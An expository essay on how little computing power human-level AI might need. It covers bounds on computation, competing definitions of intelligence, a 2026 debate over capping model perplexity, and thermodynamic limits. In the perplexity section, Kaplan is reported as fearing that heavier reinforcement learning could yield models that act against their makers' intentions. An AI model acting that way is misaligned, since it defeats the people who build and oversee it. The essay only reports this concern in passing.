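# How Little Computing Power Could Human-Level AI Need?

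## The question, and why a minimum is harder to show than a sufficient amount

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do the cognitive work people can do. Researchers have argued for decades about how much computing power it would need. They usually give the amount in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on two numbers that a computer performs each second. Most of them take the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough, but nobody has shown how little would be enough, and the published guesses vary widely.

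John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In a late-2021 debate with Richard Ngo, a fellow researcher on the risks of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that humans might eventually do so on a home computer from 1995. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The median guess on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s when Byrnes reported it in 2023, several thousand times what that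 card can do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no feasible amount of computing would let engineers produce a human-like AI by training it on data. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes this conclusion.

### One working example against every possible program

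An upper bound, or sufficient amount, is an amount of computation that is enough for the task. A lower bound, or minimum, is an amount below which no program could do it. Upper bounds usually come from working examples, and one is enough, because a program that does the task on a given machine shows that the machine is sufficient. To prove a minimum, someone has to rule out every possible program, including those nobody has thought of yet, so a long record of attempts that used a lot of computation is far from a proof.

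Byrnes illustrates the difference with multiplication. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator's chip multiplying them, which means tracking thousands of components. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude (factors of ten) longer. Someone who had seen only the simulation would have a sound upper bound on the computation needed to multiply, but would be badly wrong to call it the minimum.

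Old video games also show that the computation needed to imitate a machine depends heavily on how faithfully the copy has to follow the original's inner workings. The Super Nintendo console, from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. Byrnes cites a programmer who tried to imitate it with complete fidelity and struggled to reach normal playing speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations, with patches for particular games, had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, and players were recognisably playing the same games.

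Experts have guessed wrong about minimums even for multiplication. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers cost n² small multiplications. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do essentially better. Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student, heard the conjecture and refuted it within about a week. His method splits each number into a high half and a low half, so that the two numbers become aB + b and cB + d, where B is a power of ten. Their product is

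acB² + (ad + bc)B + bd,

which seems to call for four half-size multiplications. But ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, and the method has to work out ac and bd anyway, so three multiplications do the job of four. Applied again to the halves, the quarters and so on, the trick brings a pair of 1,024-digit numbers down from 1,048,576 digit multiplications to roughly 59,000, at the price of some extra additions. Centuries of practice with the school method had given no hint of this.

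Mathematicians can prove a weaker kind of minimum. Any program that multiplies has to read every digit, because changing a digit it skipped would change the correct answer but not the program's output. For the 1,024-digit pair, that means reading 2,048 digits. The argument covers every program, known or unknown, but the minimum it proves is far below the number of steps Karatsuba's method takes. One objection to Yudkowsky's 286 uses the same kind of argument, that the chip is too slow to read every pixel of a live video feed. McCarthy notes that a minimum is even harder to prove for a program's length than for its running time, because proving that a program is the shortest for its job, or even close to it, is an unsolvable problem.

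The brain is a working example of intelligence, so it is evidence about how much computing power is sufficient. But any figure for the brain's computing power in FLOP/s is an estimate. Joseph Carlsmith, in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. If he is right, the minimum is no higher than that. It could be a tenth or a billionth of that amount, and his estimate doesn't help determine how low it is.

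When a program uses a great deal of computation, it can mean that its designers don't know an efficient method, as with multiplication before Karatsuba's algorithm, or that the task requires it. Without a proved minimum, nobody can tell which. McCarthy therefore went further than the evidence allows when he argued that if computers need a great deal of computation to do as well as people, their designers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently.

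### What the figures count

Some published claims conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to run a finished AI system at human speed. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than any that would fit in a robot, to do the learning. The makers would then copy the results into large numbers of modest machines.

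The ratio of training computation to running computation is disputed. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain then uses in a year of work. For AI, he cites the analyst Holden Karnofsky's estimate, apparently extrapolated from language models, that the same ratio is several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no good explanation for the gap.

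His claim about a gaming PC concerns only running a human-level AI. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument is compatible with it because theirs is about building one. They grant that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but argue that finding it from examples is infeasible.

A computer may also be able to do a task but take much longer than a human. Moravec mentions vision programs that find three-dimensional objects in clutter, work he rates at 10,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Researchers had demonstrated it on 10-MIPS machines, which took about an hour. A 10,000-MIPS computer would run the same instructions in about four seconds. Similarly, suppose that thinking at human speed takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. A computer that performs a million a second could still produce one second's worth of thinking in a little over three years, if it had enough memory. A minimum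 in FLOP/s is therefore meaningful only for a required speed, and most authors choose human speed. Byrnes allows a slower speed in one forecast, which gives an 85% chance that a top gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough for human-level AI at one fifth of human speed or faster.

A slow processor only delays a program's result, but a computer without enough memory for the program and its data can't finish at all, unless it can keep swapping material in from a disk. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can fetch from its memory, also limits speed. If a program has to read 20 gigabytes for each step, a processor that fetches 1,000 gigabytes a second can take at most 50 steps a second, however fast its arithmetic.

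### From an office computer to a data centre

Five machines cover the range of hardware in these claims.

| Machine | Operations per second | Memory | Bandwidth (bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with an Intel 286 (chip of 1982) | about 10⁶ instructions | 16 MB at most | about 10⁷ |
| Home computer of 1995 | 0.7–2 × 10⁸ instructions | 8–16 MB | about 10⁸ |
| PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 (2022) | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP | 24 GB on the card | 10¹² |
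| Nvidia B200 data-centre chip (2024) | about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | about 180 GB | 8 × 10¹² |
| Cluster of 100,000 B200 chips | about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | about 18 million GB | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

The speed and memory of the 1995 machines come from Moravec's list of historical computers, and Byrnes gives the speed and bandwidth of the RTX 4090 and the memory ceiling of the 286. The other entries are round figures from the hardware's published specifications, except the last row, which multiplies the one above it by 100,000. The comparison is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The old machines' ratings count instructions of all kinds, and a 286 without a companion maths chip was much slower at floating-point arithmetic. The B200 figure is for 16-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the 32-bit numbers used for the RTX 4090 figure.

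The 286 and the cluster differ by fourteen orders of magnitude. The balance between computing speed and memory speed has also shifted. A 286 could fetch several bytes in the time it took to execute one instruction, while an RTX 4090 can do about 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. The RTX 4090 is therefore far better suited to programs that reuse each number many times than to programs that read from scattered places in memory. It is also the standard example of modest hardware, meaning one machine that a private person can buy.

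The Metaculus median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s equals about 3,600 of these gaming cards or 150 of the data-centre chips. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who posed the question on the site in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (2019), asked about a system that works at a speed comparable to human thought. The question is settled when someone publishes an estimate accurate to within a factor of five. By late 2025 the forecast, from 127 people, had fallen to 9.9 × 10¹⁶. The spread is more informative than the median. In late 2024 the quartiles were 3.6 × 10¹⁴ and 3.1 × 10¹⁹, so the middle half of the probability ran from four or five gaming cards to about 15,000 data-centre chips. Byrnes speculates that many forecasters assume no important improvement in algorithms before human-level AI arrives. Whatever they assume, a median of opinions establishes neither a lower nor an upper bound on the computing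 power needed.

### What "ruled out" can mean

A claim that human-level AI is impossible on a small machine, or on any machine, may rest on a law, a conjecture or the current state of the art.

A law or a theorem applies to everyone. The 286 can address 16 megabytes of memory, so no program on it can hold more than that in memory at once. Byrnes remarks that this is as true for a superintelligence as for a human programmer. But it doesn't tell us whether 16 megabytes is too little for a mind.

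Other prohibitions depend on an unproved conjecture. Van Rooij and colleagues call the problem of building human-like AI by learning intractable, meaning that no method solves it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size. They set out to prove that it is "NP-hard", or at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Intractability follows only if no such method exists, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

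Many optimists also rely on a conjecture when they argue that a computer can simulate the brain because it can simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object that this premise, known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is a claim about physics that has never been proved. They argue that "no amount of computation" would reproduce human intelligence, because nobody can obtain adequate mathematical models of a system as complex as a human being. They say explicitly that this obstacle has nothing to do with speed or hardware, so even if they are right, their argument doesn't establish a minimum amount of computing power.

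When people say that a small amount of computing power has been ruled out, they often mean only that nobody knows how to make it work. No one today can write a program that would give a 1995 home computer a human-level mind, but the limit may lie in what programmers know rather than in the computer. Yudkowsky's two guesses differ according to who writes the program. He guesses a 286 for a superintelligence and the 1995 machine for humans, who he supposes might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close. Byrnes asks how much hardware would be needed three years after it becomes widely known how to build an AI that does science as well as von Neumann. Present systems run on far larger machines, but this does not refute either man, because both are considering programs that nobody has written yet. Neither has such a program to show, so their guesses do not establish a sufficient amount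 either.

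## Why there is no agreed scale of intelligence to set a minimum against

A minimum amount of computation is always a minimum for some particular task. With multiplication, arithmetic fixes the right answer for every pair of numbers, so nobody can dispute when a program has failed. In general, the minimum for a test T with pass mark s is

C(T, s) = the smallest number of operations per second with which any program scores at least s on T.

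The minimum computation C is undefined until we specify a test T and a pass mark s. Raising s can increase C but never lower it, and a machine that must pass several tests needs at least as much computation as the most demanding one requires alone. Researchers have proposed many tests for human-level AI but have not agreed on one.

Goertzel (2023), who helped to popularise the term AGI, writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that it has "no broadly accepted precise definition". Even "human-level" and "general" describe different targets. Yampolskiy (2020) points out in *Human ≠ AGI* that a machine at the level of most people would fail to multiply 317 by 913 in its head, while a fully general machine could learn anything that any other machine can learn. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in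 a random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. A fully general learner would have to cope with the scrambled signals, so the minimum computing power it needs is at least as high as that of a human-level machine, and possibly far higher.

### A formula that covers every environment

The best-known attempt at a universal scale comes from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

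Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The agent, π, is a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has observed so far. An environment, μ, is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could run and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about a thousandth, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth.

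The formula gives any agent, animal or machine, a single score without reference to humans. It also ignores computation, so an agent that spends a trillion operations on each move scores the same as one that spends ten, provided they make the same moves. Someone could still use Υ as the test T and look for the least computation needed to reach a given score, but two defects make this difficult.

Nobody can compute Υ, because K can't be computed in general, for the reason McCarthy gave about shortest programs, and because the sum runs over infinitely many environments. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness produced a rough substitute by testing agents on randomly sampled short programs in BF, a tiny programming language.

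Their choice of language matters because of the second defect, which is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language, or in theoretical terms on the reference machine that runs it. For many purposes this is harmless, because the shortest descriptions in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. In Υ, however, the constant is in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

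The choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. For example, agent A earns 0.9 in a board game and 0.1 in a maze, and agent B earns the reverse. If the reference machine describes the game in 3 bits and the maze in 6, the game has a weight of 1/8 and the maze 1/64, so A scores 0.114 and B scores 0.027. If the machine instead describes the maze in 3 bits and the game in 6, the two scores swap.

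In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that presses the same button forever, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For the button-presser, that machine gives a very short description to an environment that rewards the agent for pressing that button and never rewards it again once it presses another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. On such a machine, a near-perfect score would need almost no computation. Requiring a "natural" reference machine would exclude such cases, but researchers have no agreed test of which machines are natural.

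Yampolskiy also argues that if performance is averaged over all possible problems, as in Legg's definition, then the AI programs of 2020 combined into one agent would already have beaten any individual person. Few people would accept that human-level AI existed in 2020, so most must have a different test in mind.

### Skill, or the speed of acquiring it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that developers can buy skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system earns credit on each task in proportion to

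difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

If one student masters a new kind of problem after ten worked examples and another needs ten thousand, both end up equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet also limits the range of tasks to those within human experience, which avoids Legg and Hutter's sum over every possible world. His full definition still relies on program lengths that nobody can compute, and its denominator counts information but not arithmetic. Chollet notes that one could instead measure efficiency in computation, time or energy. The choice affects the minimum computing power, because a program can often learn from fewer examples by performing more operations on each.

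Chollet's practical test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver has to work out a rule from a few solved cases and apply it to a new one. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within the test's normal computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. At least for that model, the amount of computation needed depends on the pass mark.

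The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released a harder version in March 2025. Leading models scored a few per cent at first, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. A third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, scored by how many actions a player needs compared with people. Leading models scored below 1% at its launch, but that figure could soon be out of date, as happened with the second version. Each version is a different T, so a minimum for one would not be a minimum for "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems that all three are meant to capture.

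### Ten abilities of an educated adult

Another approach takes the scale from human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The paper derives ten domains, worth ten points each, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how people's results on different mental tests correlate.

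| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scale is far more concrete than Legg and Hutter's, and it shows how uneven the models' abilities are. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

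The total is harder to defend. No theory supports weighting the ten domains equally, and other weights would give the same two models different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be crippled by an inability to remember anything new. The grouping is also based on differences among people. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have good vocabularies, but a machine's abilities need not vary together in this way. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, also argues against relying on test scores. He lists 23 properties that he thinks general intelligence needs and argues that progress on one doesn't carry over to the others. If he is right, adding points across domains makes little sense. He concedes that humans are the only available example, which makes it hard to separate what intelligence requires from what people happen to have.

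The main difficulty in setting a minimum in FLOP/s is how the definition treats speed. Speed accounts for ten points out of a hundred, so a machine that took a week over each answer could in principle still score 90. The definition would therefore set almost no minimum on operations per second if the pass mark were 90, but would require human speed if it were 100.

### Measuring difficulty in hours of human work

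Ordinary tests don't stay useful for long. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020. GPT-2 got 32.4%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 got 86.4% and GPT-4.1 got 90.2%, after which companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many tests into one index, so that easy tests separate weak models and hard tests separate strong ones. The index ranks models, but the size of a point is arbitrary and no particular value marks human-level intelligence.

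METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates this time for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon would succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. The model itself may finish in minutes, and the horizon doesn't account for how much computing it uses.

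METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks and gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Only 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the mix of tasks also shortened the horizon's doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131.

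The unit is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that longer tasks were harder for AI, except between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where length made hardly any difference. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

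*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It also reported that capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had been running into this problem all year. By January, the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks. In March, METR (2026) found that its results depended more and more on analytical choices. Correcting one statistical mistake, for example, lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. Replacing the tasks that models now pass means finding longer ones, and timing experts on jobs that last days is slow and expensive. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so those people's performance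 can no longer serve as the top of the scale.

Open-ended work poses a different problem, because no program can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's experiments with such work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model can therefore have a time horizon of more than a day on checkable software tasks and still fall short on work that requires judgement.

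Results from daily use differ even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A threshold of "a horizon of one working week" would therefore describe very different levels of ability, depending on whose tasks were used to measure it.

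### Perplexity as a speed limit

The choice of a scale became a practical matter in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use a measure called perplexity as a common yardstick. On 30 November, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI as calling perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

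Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. The product is 1/256. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, which is the fourth root of 256, or 4. This means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 here. A better model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69.

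Pachocki's argument rests on the mathematical equivalence of prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. He thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. To support its proposal for common limits on training, OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

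Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his own company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

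OpenAI's own data also suggest that capability can rise with little change in perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all of its progress came from later stages of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download, and estimated that capability among models with equal perplexity still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall.

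The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a company training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so one such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. They expect auditors to catch such an obvious trick but worry about subtler ones. The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Kaplan is also concerned that laboratories could use the waiting time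 to find better training methods.

Perplexities also can't be compared directly between companies' models, because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose another model also gives the four-token text a total probability of 1/256 but splits it into eight shorter tokens. It has predicted the text exactly as well as the first model, but its perplexity is the eighth root of 256, which is 2, half the first model's. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. This is easy to fix by testing every model on the same text and dividing the logarithm of the text's total probability by its length in characters.

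Such repairs would not turn perplexity into a scale of human-level intelligence. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Even if someone proved how much computation is needed to reach a loss of 0.69 on a given text, we would still not know how much a machine needs to do a scientist's job, unless someone also showed that the job requires that loss.

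### Three targets and three different minimums

The minimum computing power depends on the target. This is easiest to see with tasks that people have at some time treated as signs of human-level intelligence.

| Target | How to judge success | Something known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chess that beats grandmasters | Results of games | A 2009 mobile phone, at several hundred million instructions per second |
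| Passing for human in a five-minute typed chat | Judges' guesses | A language model using roughly 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s |
| Original science at von Neumann's level | No agreed test | Von Neumann's brain, whose FLOP/s nobody can measure |

Chess has fixed rules and a clear result. The computing power known to be enough for strong play has fallen a long way, and the true minimum could be lower still. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion in 1997. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a phone, won nine games and drew one at a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

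The computing power needed to pass a conversation test depends almost entirely on the pass mark and the length of the test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and a program for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 405 billion learned numbers, in 56% of the rounds. It performs about two operations per learned number for each token, so generating five tokens a second takes roughly 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 can do twenty times that, but the learned numbers, at 16 bits each, take up more than thirty times its memory. The judges also picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23% of the rounds. If fooling one judge in five counts as a pass, a 286 running ELIZA is enough. If the conversation can last for weeks and the judge is a physicist who asks for new physics,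 the test becomes as hard as the third target.

Published estimates for original science vary widely, partly because too little is known about the algorithms and partly because there is no test for it. Byrnes's forecast of an AI with von Neumann's ability on a gaming PC doesn't specify which discoveries it would have to make, how quickly, or with how much help. METR failed to get a single useful evaluation out of current models, which shows that judging such work still depends on expert opinion. Nobody has proved more than a trivial minimum for any of the three targets, but for chess it is at least clear what a proof would have to show.

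Goertzel doubts that the lack of a definition does practical harm, since biologists study viruses and build synthetic organisms without a crisp definition of life. Policy may not need a precise definition either. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms of perplexity but still support a cap, because it would slow development somewhat and regulators could amend it as faults emerged. They would also limit progress in training methods and want a neutral third party to run the scheme. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz prefers limiting perplexity to limiting computation, the measure some laws already use, because perplexity also reflects gains from more efficient methods.

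This reply works for policy, because a regulator's threshold only has to track danger reasonably well among the systems companies are building now, and the regulator can move it if it misses some. But a measure that ranks today's models fairly well is not enough to prove a lower bound, which also has to cover programs nobody has written.

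## What physical law limits

The laws of physics apply to every program, including those nobody has written, so they seem a natural place to look for a minimum for computing power. They set firm limits on computers, the best known of which concerns heat.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer can't erase information without giving off heat. When a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it held before, two possible pasts lead to the same present. The lost distinction ends up in the random motion of the surroundings, as heat. The least heat per erased bit, the Landauer limit, is

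E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 K the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary chips routinely erase bits. An AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it. When all four input pairs are equally likely, the gate destroys about 1.2 bits per operation. Arithmetic on longer numbers destroys more. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures per operation. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more.

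A human brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 K, where erasing a bit costs at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, a ceiling that Carlsmith uses in one of his estimates of the brain's computing power. An RTX 4090 draws about 450 watts. At 300 K that would pay for at most 1.6 × 10²³ erasures per second, or roughly 10²² FLOP/s at ten erasures per operation. The card's actual speed, 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, is some eight orders of magnitude lower. (That speed is for 32-bit numbers, which lose more bits per operation, so a like-for-like gap would be a little smaller.)

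Estimates for whole AI models are similar. In *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, the physicist Alexei Tkachenko (2025) considers a language model with 65 billion parameters, or learned numbers. Present hardware uses about 1 joule for each token, while a digital machine at the Landauer limit would use about 10⁻⁸ joules. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) puts the gap between today's AI and the thermodynamic limit at nine orders of magnitude.

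Landauer's limit caps the number of operations per joule, but it doesn't determine how many operations intelligence requires. The school method of multiplication and Karatsuba's method are subject to the same limit on the same chip, although the school method needs far more operations for long numbers. If someone proved a minimum number of operations for human-level AI, the limit would imply a minimum power, which would probably be tiny. At ten erasures per operation, Metaculus's late-2025 median of 9.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s corresponds to about 3 milliwatts. Even the upper quartile from late 2024, 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, corresponds to less than a watt.

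### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit sets no minimum heat for a computation that erases no information. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way to avoid the limit is logically reversible computing, in which the outputs always contain enough information to reconstruct the inputs. Reversible computing also needs circuits that recover the energy they use instead of releasing it as heat. An AND gate becomes reversible if it keeps both inputs and flips a third bit whenever both are 1.

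The kept inputs pile up in memory, and erasing them would release the heat that keeping them avoided. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing them. The machine runs the program, copies the answer and then runs the program backwards until the rest of its memory returns to its starting state. This roughly doubles the number of operations and takes extra memory, but it lowers the minimum heat. Minimizing the energy for a task can therefore require more operations.

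Some calculations are already nearly reversible. The simplest possible model multiplies each input by one fixed number, and dividing by that number recovers the input. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) therefore predicts that running such a model must release almost no heat under Landauer's principle, apart from the heat due to information lost in rounding. Larger models add many products into a single number. The products can't be recovered from the sum alone, so the paper predicts that running these models must release some heat.

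Tkachenko removes even that energy requirement, in theory, by giving up digital bits. A digital bit has two stable states, and resetting it erases the record of which one it was in. He describes a physical network of elastic elements that has only one resting state for each input. If the input changes slowly enough, the network stays in the resting state for the current input, and the energy used to move it is recovered when it moves back. The minimum energy for running the network is then zero.

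At the fastest useful speed, running the network takes about kT of energy for each number in its widest layer, however many multiplications connect the layers. For the 65-billion-parameter model, this is around 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token, five or six orders of magnitude below the digital Landauer figure. Only learning requires energy that running more slowly can't eliminate, a few kT for each parameter. Tkachenko tested the theory on a simulated network with 1,510 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. His design leaves out attention, a central part of today's language models, and a real device would also need energy for control, memory and converting data. Still, if the theory is right, even the minimum energy for a given network depends on the kind of machine that runs it.

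### Limits on speed

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any machine can compute, reversible or not. Margolus and Levitin showed in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that a system with average energy E above its lowest state can pass through at most 4E/h fully distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant. Parallel processing doesn't raise the total rate, because dividing the energy among N logic gates makes each of them N times slower (Seth Lloyd, *Computational capacity of the universe*, 2002).

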